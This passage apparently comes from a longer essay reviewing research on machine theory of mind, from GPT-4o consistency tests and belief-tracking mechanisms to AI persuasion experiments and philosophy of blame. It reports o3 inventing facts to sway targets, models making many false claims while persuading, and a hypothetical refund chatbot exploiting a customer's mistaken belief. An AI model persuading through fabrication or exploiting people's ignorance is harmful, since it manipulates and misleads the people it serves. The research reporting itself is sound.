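All these tests compare a model's answers or choices with the right ones, but a model could get them right without understanding why they are right. Similarly, someone who has memorised the tide tables for one harbour can predict high water there without knowing that the moon affects the tides. His ignorance would show only if he had to predict the tides at a different harbour or work out the moon's position from the tide. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of test on a language model, checking whether it could apply what it knew in a new setting and reason from an effect back to its cause.

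Starting from the word "theory", they define having a theory of mind as having a causal model of how mental states produce behaviour, and using that same model to predict and explain what people do. The model should be *coherent*, combining beliefs, desires and costs systematically; *abstract*, so that it works in situations that look quite different; and *consistent*, so that its explanations fit its predictions. It doesn't have to resemble the human one. A system with odd but stable ideas about what people want could still have a model that is abstract and consistent.

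In November 2024, the researchers tested the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had released that May. In the first study, a character named Jason stands in the corner of a room, next to a closed box. A covered basket is about fifty steps away in the opposite corner. Each contains apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has beliefs about the contents, and he either likes both fruits or dislikes one of them. The researchers gave GPT-4o every combination of 9 possible sets of beliefs, 3 sets of desires and 9 sets of actual contents, 243 cases in all, and asked which container Jason would open. They recorded the probability GPT-4o gave to each answer.

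They compared these predictions with a simple rule-based model of human reasoning, in which Jason weighs the fruit he expects to find against the walk, and with versions of that model that left out beliefs, desires or costs. GPT-4o's predictions agreed best with the full model, so they met the study's standard for coherence. However, the task was easy. In 85% of cases, the full model predicts that Jason will choose the box, because walking to the basket makes sense only if he thinks the box holds nothing but fruit he dislikes.

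The second study used the same logic with a different story. Jason's counterpart is at a foreign film festival and doesn't speak the language. One two-hour film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90. Each is an action film, a romance or both, and he has beliefs about which. The earlier film corresponds to the box, the later one to the basket, and the wait to the walk, so every case in one task has an exact counterpart in the other.

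GPT-4o had to predict a character's actions and, in a second task, infer the character's beliefs, desires, or both from what the character did. If it had used a single abstract model for both tasks, its answers in one should have closely predicted its answers in the other. The table gives the correlation between the two tasks, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the tasks | 95% interval |
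|---|---|---|
| The character's action | 0.48 | 0.41 to 0.56 |
| His beliefs | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.85 |
| His desires | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.27 |
| Beliefs and desires together | 0.39 | 0.20 to 0.57 |

Only the beliefs carried over reliably. GPT-4o's inferences about Jason's taste in fruit barely helped the researchers predict its inferences about his counterpart's taste in films.

The third study looked for consistency within each task, in case GPT-4o had one theory for fruit and another for films. Bayes' rule gives the explanation that a set of predictions commits someone to. For a belief, and taking Jason's desires as known,

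P(belief if action) ∝ P(action if belief) × P(belief).

Suppose Jason dislikes oranges and thinks there are apples in the basket. GPT-4o gives a probability of 0.9 that he will cross the room if he believes the box holds only oranges, 0.05 if he believes it holds only apples, and 0.05 if he believes it holds both. If the three beliefs are initially equally likely and Jason crosses the room, the probability that he believes the box holds only oranges is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.9. A consistent reasoner should give roughly that answer when asked what Jason believes. In both tasks, GPT-4o's inferences didn't match the ones its own predictions implied.

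The researchers then ran an easier test. They took the belief or desire GPT-4o had inferred from an action, added it to the story and checked whether GPT-4o would predict that action. Many different inferences could pass, so a system with any stable theory of mind should nearly always succeed. GPT-4o fell short of that in both tasks. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that it lacks a theory of mind and succeeds at social tasks without one.

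The consistency failures are the strongest part of this case, because they come from comparing GPT-4o only with itself. The correlation of 0.48 is harder to interpret. Suppose GPT-4o had given plain answers and had chosen the distant option in 15% of cases in both tasks, as the rule-based model does. A correlation of 0.48 would then mean that its answers matched about 87% of the time, compared with 74% by chance. When it sent Jason across the room, it would have sent his counterpart to the later film only a little over half the time. Those are the cases that depend on what Jason thinks, so the failure is real, though it is narrower than a reader might infer from the correlation.

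Some of the mismatch could also be reasonable. Fifty steps is a short walk and 85 extra minutes is a long wait, so a sensible person might walk for an apple but not wait for a romance. The study compares GPT-4o with rules that stand in for people, not with people doing both tasks, and nobody's answers would match perfectly. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) notes that people may also rely on simpler heuristics instead of explicit social reasoning.

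The result may not hold for newer models. GPT-4o had to answer immediately, and a model that writes out its reasoning could work through both tasks in the same way. Muchovej and colleagues expect other language models to do no better, because such models struggle to infer causes from statistical regularities. But they tested only GPT-4o, and they say that later models could develop a theory of mind.

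### Characters' beliefs inside the network

Researchers can also look inside a network for representations of what characters believe. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict some fact from the network's internal activity. Researchers run the model on many stories in which, say, Anne knows where the marble is and Sally doesn't, and record the numbers the network computes along the way. They train the probe to predict each character's beliefs from those numbers, then test it on stories it hasn't seen. In 2024, Zhu and colleagues found that simple probes could identify the beliefs of different characters.

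A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model might never use it. Zhu and colleagues therefore also changed the activity that encoded the beliefs, which substantially changed how well the model did on theory-of-mind questions. This is better evidence that the model uses the information, but it doesn't explain how the model gets from a story to an answer.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced that process in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. They mainly studied Llama-3-70B-Instruct, from 2024, along with a larger Llama model and a smaller Qwen model. In a typical story, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if that person couldn't know.

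The network processes text in layers and keeps a running set of numbers for each token, which each layer updates. It can also copy information from an earlier token to a later one by a process called attention, which looks for tokens whose numbers match what the later token needs. When someone asks what Carla believes is in the cup, the network does roughly the following:

1. It tags each character, object and drink by order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and the beer are each "first" of their kind, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are each "second".
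2. It copies the tags of the character and the object to the drink that goes with them. The token "coffee" now carries the tags for Carla and the cup as well as its own.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it copies their tags to the last token before the answer. Attention then looks back for the drink with matching tags and brings back that drink's own tag, "second". The researchers call this the *binding lookback*.
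4. It looks back again, this time for the drink with the tag "second", and brings back the word "coffee". This is the *answer lookback*.

The mechanism works rather like a cloakroom, where the attendant pins half of a numbered ticket to each coat and gives the other half to its owner, so that nobody has to remember whose coat is whose. Because the network processes the story before it receives the question, it is useful to tag everything.

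The evidence comes from copying activity from one run of the model into another. The researchers wrote a second story that puts Carla and her cup first and fills it with tea. They then copied the activity at the last token from the second run into the first, one layer at a time. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea", because by then it had retrieved the word. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer". That answer is wrong for both stories, but it is what should happen if those layers hold the tag "first" and not yet a word, because beer is the first drink in the original story. It would be hard to explain if the model had only learned which words tend to go together.

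The network uses a further step to track who saw what. If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, Bob should know about the coffee. The network marks that sentence with its own tag, and later tokens use a copy of the tag to retrieve information about Carla, which the model then treats as available to Bob. Replacing the activity for "cannot observe" with the activity for "can observe" changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink. This worked in layers 10–23 when the researchers replaced the activity at the sentence itself, and after layer 31 when they replaced it at the question. In the layers between, they had to replace it at both places, because replacing only one left the two copies of the tag mismatched. The researchers are less sure exactly what information the network retrieves at this step.

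This finding changes how one should read the early dispute. In these stories, the models keep track of which character goes with which fact, rather than just recognising the plot and repeating its usual ending. Prakash and colleagues call this strong evidence of a systematic solution. But the stories are very simple and state who can see whom, and the researchers studied only stories that the model had answered correctly. They also found evidence of the same mechanism in an existing set of tests, but it may fail when a model has to infer that Sam can see through the bag.

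The mechanism also may not be specific to minds. It would work equally well for tracking which drawer holds which file, and it doesn't connect what Bob believes with what he wants or will do next. Zaitchik's photograph task addressed a similar problem in studying children by comparing how they reason about outdated beliefs and outdated pictures.

Tsvilodub and colleagues applied this idea to the internal workings of language models. They asked whether models use some of the same mechanisms for theory of mind and for pragmatic reasoning, which is working out what a speaker implies beyond the literal words. Among 48 openly available models, those better at one were generally better at the other (correlation 0.68). Theory-of-mind scores also predicted pragmatic scores better than general language ability did.

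Then, in 20 of the models, they looked for units (single numbers in the network's activity) that responded differently to stories about minds than to matched stories about something else. In one pair, Tom looks for keys that Mia has moved, and the matched story is about a printed bus timetable that has gone out of date. They switched off the units with the largest difference, at most 1% of the total, and tested the models again. As a control, they switched off the same number of units that showed hardly any difference.

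Switching off the first set made the models worse at both theory of mind and pragmatics, slightly more than the control did. Theory-of-mind performance fell by 0.25 on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, only 0.06 more than in the control. General language ability didn't clearly fall, but the analysis couldn't confirm that pragmatics had fallen more than general language ability. The units that the researchers found with stories about communication should have mattered most for pragmatics, but switching them off didn't have the predicted effect.

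Switching off the "mind" units hurt the models' ability to track objects and their states about as much as it hurt theory of mind. This fits the lookback mechanism, which could support both abilities. Tsvilodub and colleagues call their evidence for shared social mechanisms "suggestive", and much of what is shared may be this kind of tracking.

A model could therefore have a real mechanism for tracking beliefs and still lack a theory of mind in Muchovej and colleagues' sense. Such a theory is a general account of why people do things. It includes keeping track of who has seen what, but it also connects beliefs with desires and both with action, and GPT-4o was least reliable on desires. The experiments used different models, so we can't conclude from them that GPT-4o works this way.

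An internal representation of beliefs does not settle the philosophical disputes about machine minds either. Prakash and colleagues warn against taking their results as evidence of sentience or moral agency. Keshet could accept all of these experiments and still say that the tags are about Bob and Carla only for the researchers who interpret them. A functionalist would be more impressed, because the tags play a small part of the causal role that a belief about someone's belief plays in a person.

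Experiments of this kind could test whether the refund chatbot used the customer's mistaken belief that she has no claim, which its messages alone can't show. Researchers could look for activity in the model that encodes her belief, then change that activity and see whether the chatbot still offers her the voucher. If the change made no difference, the chatbot may have produced its line about other customers' preferences without using her belief. If the offer disappeared, the chatbot had been relying on her mistake, and it would be harder to excuse the message by saying that the chatbot didn't know what she thought.

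## Can a system persuade people without modelling their minds?

The refund chatbot's line about other customers preferring the voucher would probably work on many people who complain, whoever they are. Sales scripts rely on this. A clerk might instead choose the line because he has noticed that this customer doesn't know the policy and hates making a fuss.

The clerk uses *planning theory of mind*, a causal model of another person's mind that lets him choose actions to change what that person believes or does. This requires more than the Sally-Anne task does. Someone can predict that Sally will look in the basket just by knowing that people look for things where they last saw them, but to get her to look in the box, they have to work out what she would need to see or hear first. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tests whether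 o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025, has this ability, and whether it can persuade people without it.

### A game of selective disclosure

In the game MindGames, a persuader chats with a target who must choose one of three proposals for, say, regulating language models. Each proposal raises, lowers or leaves unchanged three things, such as the models' safety, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The target likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each of these. The persuader knows all nine effects and wants the target to choose a particular proposal. The target doesn't know some of the effects and starts out favouring a different proposal.

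Suppose the persuader wants A. The target values safety, speed and trust at +1 each and counts any effect it doesn't know about as 0.

| What the target has learned | A | B | C | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C raises speed | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| Also that A raises speed and C lowers safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Also that B raises speed and trust | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

The persuader has to reveal two particular facts and keep quiet about B. Praising A isn't enough. If the target learns only that A raises speed, A and C tie at 1, and the target in the first experiment breaks ties in favour of the proposal it preferred earlier. Telling the target everything makes B win. Moore and colleagues built every game so that both simple strategies fail.

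They also worked out how often a persuader would win by luck. Of the nine facts, the target must hear two and must not hear two others, and the remaining five make no difference. A persuader who reveals *n* facts at random, possibly repeating some, wins with probability

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

The first factor is the chance of never mentioning either harmful fact. The bracket is the chance that both necessary facts come up among the other seven. Their product is highest at *n* = 6, at about 7.5%.

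The game has a *revealed* version, in which the persuader can see what the target knows and values, and a *hidden* version, in which the persuader has to find this out by asking. Moore and colleagues treat success in the hidden version as the mark of planning theory of mind.

The target in the first experiment was a program that answers questions about what it knows and likes, volunteers nothing, believes everything it hears and ignores rhetoric. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, had already used this program to compare 124 people with o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024. When players weren't told what the target knew and liked, people won 11 percentage points more often than o1-preview. When players were told, o1-preview won 78% of its games and people won 22%. The 2026 paper compares the same human results with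 o3's and adds two experiments with people as targets.

| Target | Target's mind | o3 won | People won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Program | Revealed | 65% | 22% |
| People playing assigned roles | Hidden | 51% | 34% (difference not significant) |
| People playing assigned roles | Revealed | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own views | Hidden | 43% | 37% (difference not significant) |
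| People with their own views | Revealed | 94% | 54% |

### Why o3 failed to persuade the program

When the program's mind was hidden, o3 did no better than chance. It revealed about twice as many facts per game as people did (5.3 against 2.5) and asked fewer questions (4.7 against 6.1). In one game, o3 opened by praising proposal A for speeding up development and raising public trust, and repeated this pitch twice before asking what the program valued. The program disliked both effects. o3 then claimed that A's effect on safety was several times larger than the others, although the game gives effects no sizes. One person who won a game about education began by asking the program what it was choosing and what it liked. After learning that the program disliked economic competitiveness, this person pointed out that its favourite proposal would increase competitiveness.

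Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 and people have different styles of theory of mind. In their view, people have a causal model of the target, while o3 relies on associations between what it can observe and what tends to work. They admit that other explanations could also fit their results. o3 may be poor at planning over several steps, at holding information in mind or at tracking who knows what, or it may have coped badly with such an unhelpful partner. GPT-4o, which sorted the persuaders' messages so that the program could choose a scripted reply, may also have sorted some of them wrongly. In a check of 74 messages, it missed 8 of the 34 that a human rater thought had disclosed something.

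In the revealed version, where o3 knew what the target wanted, it succeeded 65% of the time, so it could usually work out which facts would change the target's choice. It was weaker at finding out what the target wanted and then using the answer. Poor multi-step planning could explain this weakness as well as a missing model of minds could.

The program's likes and dislikes also varied at random, so it might oppose public trust or student achievement. o3's opening pitch about trust would have been sensible with most real people, and knowing what most people want is part of understanding them. But o3 could have asked the program straight away, as the successful players did. Many people didn't ask straight away either. Some never won a game, while a minority won every game they played.

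### The same game with human targets

In the second experiment, the targets were people who received a set of values and a bonus for choosing the proposal that best fit those values. In the third, the targets acted on their own views, which the researchers estimated from a survey. o3 now did at least as well as the human persuaders in every comparison.

The exact percentages deserve little weight. Moore and colleagues kept only 184 of 413 games in the second experiment and 146 of 422 in the third, mostly because they dropped every game in which the target's opening choice didn't match the values they were supposed to have. The 94% is 17 wins in 18 games, and after a correction for testing several hypotheses, that lead over people narrowly misses significance (p = 0.051). When the mismatched games are included, o3's lead in the third experiment is significant in both versions. The exclusions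 therefore probably didn't create o3's advantage, but they make its size very uncertain.

The contrast with the first experiment is much clearer. o3 persuaded the program in 6% of hidden games and human targets in 43–51%, even though it had almost stopped asking questions (0.4 per game in the second experiment and 0.6 in the third).

To see why people gave in, Moore and colleagues worked out what the program would have chosen after each conversation. In the hidden games of the second experiment, it would have chosen the persuader's proposal only 2% of the time, whether the persuader was o3 or a person. Human targets were evidently responding to more than the selected facts. Some of this was harmless, because when two proposals were equally good, a person could switch to oblige the persuader, while the program kept its earlier choice. Across the second experiment, people and the program made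 different but equally good choices in 20% of games, and in another 19% the person chose better than the program would have.

o3 also supplied arguments that weren't in the game. In a scenario about ocean energy, the proposals specified only whether energy production, marine life and coastal incomes would rise or fall. o3 told one target that proposal B's turbines turned slowly and had frames that acted as artificial reefs, and that 2% of the project's revenue would restore kelp and coral. The target chose B.

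Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 succeeded by giving people large amounts of information. Their figures give this little support, because the number of facts a persuader revealed didn't predict success, and in the role-playing experiment longer messages were associated with less success. But their count of facts covers only the nine effects in the game, so it leaves out inventions like the reefs.

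Human persuaders relied on the same shortcuts. They asked 1.3–1.6 questions per hidden game when the target was a person, compared with 6.1 when it was the program. So people who can reason carefully about someone else's mind often don't when the other person is cooperative. Successful persuasion is therefore poor evidence that a person or a model has planning theory of mind, and persuading without using it doesn't show that the persuader lacks it.

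### Planting beliefs without talking

In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) report a result that seems to contradict the first MindGames experiment. They put the model in Anne's position instead of the onlooker's. It receives a list of beliefs the characters should have, and moves people and objects between rooms to produce them. Suppose the goal is for Olivia to end up in the cafeteria, believing that the laptop is in the break room when it is in reception. The model can bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception without her seeing. Harder tasks involve what one character believes about another's beliefs, or combine up to three such goals.

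Slater and colleagues gave 600 tasks to six models and divided the same 600 among 40 people who had passed two practice tasks. The people dragged characters and objects around a screen. GPT-5 completed about 80% of all the tasks. It also completed about 80% of those that involved planting false beliefs, compared with 55% for people and 48% for the next best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

GPT-5, people and Claude 3 Haiku all scored just under 90% on tasks that involved only true beliefs, even though Haiku, a small model from early 2024, completed only one of the 440 false-belief tasks. Tasks with only true beliefs evidently require little reasoning about minds, perhaps because the player can often succeed by gathering everyone in a room and letting them watch. The false-belief tasks are the fairer comparison with MindGames, since both require the player to keep someone from finding something out.

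The two results conflict less than they seem to. Slater's characters start with no beliefs about the scene, believe only what they observe and always go where the model sends them, so the model doesn't need to question them or discover their desires. The task is therefore much closer to the revealed version of MindGames, in which o3 beat people by an even wider margin. Both experiments suggest that recent models are good at working out what would change someone's mind once they know how that mind works. Only the hidden version of MindGames tests whether they can find this out in conversation. GPT-5 is also newer than o3, so some of the difference may be due to progress in the models.

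The results conflict if one takes Moore and colleagues to mean that language models can't plan changes to other people's beliefs at all, because GPT-5 planned such changes over many steps, including changes to beliefs about beliefs. Slater and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have used shortcuts, and their task can't rule this out. In their simulated rooms, "people believe what they last saw" is all a player needs to know about minds, so a player who knows only that rule will act just like one who understands why it holds.

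GPT-5's success also varied more between settings, such as a hospital and a wedding reception, than people's did. Slater and colleagues take this as a sign that it may rely on associations with particular words. Question-and-answer tests did not reliably predict its performance either. It completed 74 false-belief tasks after failing the question version of the same task, and failed 62 after answering all the questions correctly.

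### What makes a chatbot persuasive

MindGames involves a few hundred games about imaginary proposals. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured persuasion on real political questions, using 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 issues. Each person rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement, discussed it with a model that was trying to change that rating, and rated it again. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The final ratings typically differed by 9.4 points from those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

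The experiments varied the models, their training and their instructions. The gains below are in points on the same scale.

| Change to the system | Gain in persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | 1.59 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, with different later training | 3.50 |
| A second model that picks the most promising reply (open models) | 2.32 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
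| Information about the person | 0.43 |

The researchers tried three ways of using personal information. They gave the model the person's opening rating and written explanation of it, trained the model on conversations accompanied by such details, and gave the details to the model that picked replies. The last two methods also used nine facts such as age, gender and party. No method added more than one point in any experiment. On average, personal information made the models only about 5% more persuasive.

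The facts-and-evidence instruction worked better than seven alternatives, including storytelling. Two of the alternatives, moral reframing and deep canvassing, were less persuasive than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Moral reframing presents a position in terms of the other person's values. Deep canvassing, a technique from door-to-door campaigning, relies on getting people to talk about their own experiences and listening to them. One would expect these two methods to gain most from understanding the listener.

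The successful methods all produced more claims of fact. Across the eight strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the conditions, and 75% among models that companies such as OpenAI had trained for general use.

More claims also meant more mistakes. A language model with web search rated 81% of the claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The false claims themselves don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, since telling a Llama model to make things up led to more false claims without significantly changing persuasion. The errors look more like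 a by-product of making so many claims so quickly.

The model that picks replies suggests that a system may need to know little about people's minds to persuade them. It was trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a person's rating would change, given the conversation so far. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least twelve possible replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the 2024 version of GPT-4o. The method doesn't require the system to work out why a reply succeeds. The system might have learned something about people's beliefs, but it would be just as useful if it had only learned which kinds of reply precede a change of rating.

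### Models against expert persuaders

Professional persuaders usually think that reading the other person is a large part of the job. If they are right, experts should have an advantage over models that persuade by presenting many facts. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments with 6,923 people to persuade. The first three experiments used a total of six models, from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and compared each persuader's effect with that of a chat about a neutral topic.

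| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | The models' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and were paid for about eight hours of research, and the best could win £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI, studied how it had been prompted and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation but were only about one point more persuasive, a gain that could be due to chance. The models were still 4.1 points more persuasive than they were. None of the 275 people in the first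 two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the models' average.

The models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited them to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Without those limits, the models had written 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. With the limits, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

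At the earlier experiments' rate of 0.3 points per claim, losing 25 claims should have lowered the models' persuasiveness by 7.5 points, but it fell by only 4.2. Additional claims therefore seem to count for less when there are already many, though the two sets of experiments used different models. The number of claims still accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness across 13 groups of human and AI conversations. After adjustment for the number of claims, models and people no longer clearly differed in persuasiveness.

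The limit changed both the length and the speed of the models' messages, so it isn't clear which mattered. Longer messages also leave more room for other things, such as replies to what the other person has said. But the number of claims was more closely related to persuasion than the number of words, which suggests that length alone isn't the explanation. Hackenburg and colleagues don't know why claims work. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a given person, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. If either of the last two explanations is right, a system could make up for knowing little about its listener by making many claims.

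Whether the claims were true also made little difference. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did, and people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly any more likely to think their partner had lied.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. People talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The canvassers raised 6.6 pence more per person than a neutral chat did, and Claude raised 21.3 pence more. The researchers had told Claude to explain concretely what a donation would achieve.

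These effects fade. When the researchers contacted people from the first three experiments again, five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable level. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. The participants were volunteers in paid surveys, typing to strangers for about 15 minutes. Outside a study, many of them would have stopped reading much sooner, and a good canvasser's skill may depend on face and voice.

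### Does tailoring to the person matter?

On political questions, giving a model extra information about the person increases its persuasive effect by only an estimated 0.43 points, about a fifth of the gain from telling it to use facts. The estimate comes from a very large sample, and three different methods gave similar results. A gain that small could still decide a close vote if a campaign reached millions of people, but it can't explain why these systems are persuasive.

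Evidence from the human persuaders supports the same conclusion. In 71% of their conversations in the 2026 experiments, they reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts. Hackenburg and colleagues found these conversations no more persuasive than the ones that relied on facts. This evidence is weaker because the persuaders chose their own methods and described them afterwards. A persuader may have turned to listening when the facts weren't working.

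None of this measures how much it helps to respond to what someone says. In the 2025 experiments, the models without personal information could still read and answer every message, and people often volunteer the most useful facts about themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message the same model had written in advance, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. Some of that gain may come from answering each person's objections, but a conversation also contains more claims than a short message. To separate the two, researchers could show some people the replies a model had written for somebody else with the same opening view. This would keep the number of claims the same and change only how well the replies fit what the reader had said.

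How well people feel understood is not a reliable substitute for such a test, because the feeling seems to depend partly on how much the other side writes. The canvassers received lower empathy ratings than Claude did. But when the researchers restricted only the length and timing of the models' messages in the second experiment, people's ratings of how well their partner understood them fell by 6.8 points.

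Tailoring should matter much more when one particular fact about a person decides the outcome. The program in MindGames was an extreme case, since it compared everything it heard with fixed aims and general arguments could not move it. People are more like that program when they know what they want and check what they hear. If the customer with the broken coffee machine already knows about the thirty days, a longer list of the voucher's advantages probably won't change her mind. A persuader would have to find out what else is stopping her from claiming, perhaps a lost receipt, and o3 was bad at finding out such things. But a customer who hasn't read the policy, and assumes that the chatbot has, is much easier to persuade.

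## Does moral responsibility require social understanding?

Suppose a chatbot misinforms a customer about a refund policy. When she reads the policy, she writes back, "You had no right to tell me that." She is complaining about what it told her and also demanding that it deal with her honestly, and people normally make demands only of someone who can understand them. Some philosophers think all blame involves a demand of this kind. If they are right, a system that can recite the refund policy but can't understand what one person may demand of another can't deserve blame.

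### Blame as a demand

Strawson thought that if you take the objective attitude towards someone, you can fight or negotiate with him, but you can't quarrel or reason with him. His examples of people who prompt this attitude include those who never feel bound by an obligation or guilty about breaking one. Strawson wrote that to the extent that we see someone in this way, we don't see him as a morally responsible agent.

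Strawson said little about why some people are exempt from resentment. Watson (2012), in *La responsabilité et les limites du mal*, the French translation of an essay from 1987, points out that Strawson's theory explains excuses much better than exemptions. If a man bumps into you because someone pushed him, he showed you no ill will, so you have nothing to resent. But a child can be malicious, and a sociopath can be indifferent to your pain. If resentment only responded to bad attitudes, it would be as fitting towards them as towards anyone else. Watson answers that exemptions mark the limits of intelligible moral demands. Blaming someone involves more than noting his faults. Holton, in *Free Will XI*, a set of lecture notes, presents Watson's idea as the claim that the reactive attitudes are a form of address, and it makes little sense to address a demand to someone who can't understand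 it.

Stephen Darwall adds that the speaker needs the authority to make a demand. The customer could give a clerk two kinds of reason to pay. She could tell him that £160 would do her more good than it does the shop, which any passer-by could also point out. Or she could tell him that the shop owes her the money and that she is claiming it. The second reason depends on her authority to make the claim, and Darwall calls such reasons *second-personal*. In his view, anyone who gives a second-personal reason has to assume that the listener can accept the speaker's authority and hold himself to the demand.

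Put together, these ideas link responsibility to social understanding:

1. To blame someone is to address a moral demand to them.
2. Such a demand is apt only if its target can grasp it as coming from a person with the standing to make it.
3. Grasping it in this way takes social understanding, because the target has to recognise the speaker as someone with her own point of view who is making a claim, as opposed to a threat or a noise.
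4. So a system without social understanding can't be accountable.

An obvious problem with the first step is that people blame the dead, and often blame the living without telling them. Watson allows for this by saying that if the offender is dead or out of reach, what blame implies about how to treat him is only hypothetical.

Smith, in *Gary Watson*, raises a deeper problem. Strawson explains being responsible in terms of when it is correct to hold someone responsible. Smith reverses the order of explanation, so that it is correct to hold someone responsible because he *is* responsible. Suppose the clerk lies to the customer on Monday and falls into a coma on Tuesday. Nobody can usefully demand anything of him while he is in the coma, but he is still to blame for the lie.

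The argument still holds if it is about what the agent could understand when it acted. The customer had a claim to an honest answer before she complained. A clerk who couldn't grasp this might still have told her the truth, by luck or by following a rule, but her entitlement couldn't have been his reason. Respecting a claim takes much the same ability as understanding a complaint that it was violated.

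Watson found another consequence of the view disturbing. He discusses Robert Harris, a murderer who seemed unresponsive to moral demands of any kind. If it makes no sense to address such demands to Harris, he is exempt from responsibility. *The limits of evil and the role of moral address* (1998) summarises the worry as extreme evil becoming its own excuse. Many people would rather say that Harris refused to respond to moral demands than that he couldn't.

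On Smith's account of capacities, someone who has a capacity but fails to use it would have succeeded in many similar situations, while someone who lacks it would not. We can only estimate what a murderer would have done in those situations, but a tester can find out what a chatbot would do by sending it many variants of the same complaint.

### Psychopathy

Jack Henry Abbott, a convict with a diagnosis of psychopathy, wrote that he knew a whole range of emotions only through words and reading, and that he could imagine feeling them but did not feel them. Nerantzi (2025) begins *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?* with Abbott's account and then asks how far AI agents resemble people like him.

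She separates cognitive empathy, which is working out what someone thinks or feels, from affective empathy, which is sharing the feeling. Strong psychopathic traits often go with weak affective empathy, but not with weak cognitive empathy. (The diagnosis covers a very mixed group of people, so none of this is true of everyone who has it.)

Philosophers disagree about whether such people are morally responsible. Levy and Jeanette Kennett are among those who deny it. In Nerantzi's reconstruction, their side argues that responding to moral reasons takes both emotional and cognitive capacities, so someone without the emotional capacities can repeat moral language but can't respond to the reasons it expresses.

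Much of the evidence comes from experiments that James Blair and colleagues published in the 1990s. Moral rules, such as the rule against hitting people, protect others' welfare and rights, while conventional rules, such as the rule against talking in class, only keep order. Children learn to tell the two apart, but the people with psychopathy in these studies failed to. When the researchers asked why it is wrong to hit a child to make her cry, some replied, "It's not socially acceptable."

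In *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, Levy defends volitionist theories of responsibility, which require the agent to have had choice or control, over attributionist theories such as Scanlon's. On the volitionist view, a person can be bad without being blameworthy. Levy has also argued that people with psychopathy can't express the kind of ill will that moral blame responds to. If a man sees hurting someone as no different in kind from bad manners, his cruelty doesn't show the contempt for a moral claim that it would show in most people.

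The experiments support this only weakly. Plenty of people without psychopathy would struggle to say why it is wrong to hit a child, and "it's not socially acceptable" may be the best answer an inarticulate person can give. Someone who fails to separate the two kinds of rule might also be treating both as serious, rather than both as etiquette. Other critics accept the finding but question its importance. Heidi Maibom, for instance, doubts that the distinction should matter in law and argues that empathy is not the only route to deep moral understanding.

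Attributionists object to Levy's whole approach. Scanlon says that someone who can't see why another person's injury should count against his action still takes the view that it doesn't count. Talbert thinks that rejecting moral reasons in this way is itself blameworthy. That seems right about someone who considers the injury and dismisses it. But a person can fail to count a reason without having taken any view of it, as when a toddler grabs a toy without having concluded that the other child's tears are irrelevant.

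Shoemaker's division allows both sides to be partly right, since a person with psychopathy can merit disdain for his cruelty without being accountable for it. Even without this division, the dispute shows that theory of mind isn't sufficient for responsibility. Both sides accept that many people with psychopathy are good at inferring other people's mental states. Those who deny that they are responsible think this skill leaves out what matters, while those who hold them responsible do so because of their general ability to reason about what to do.

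### Autism

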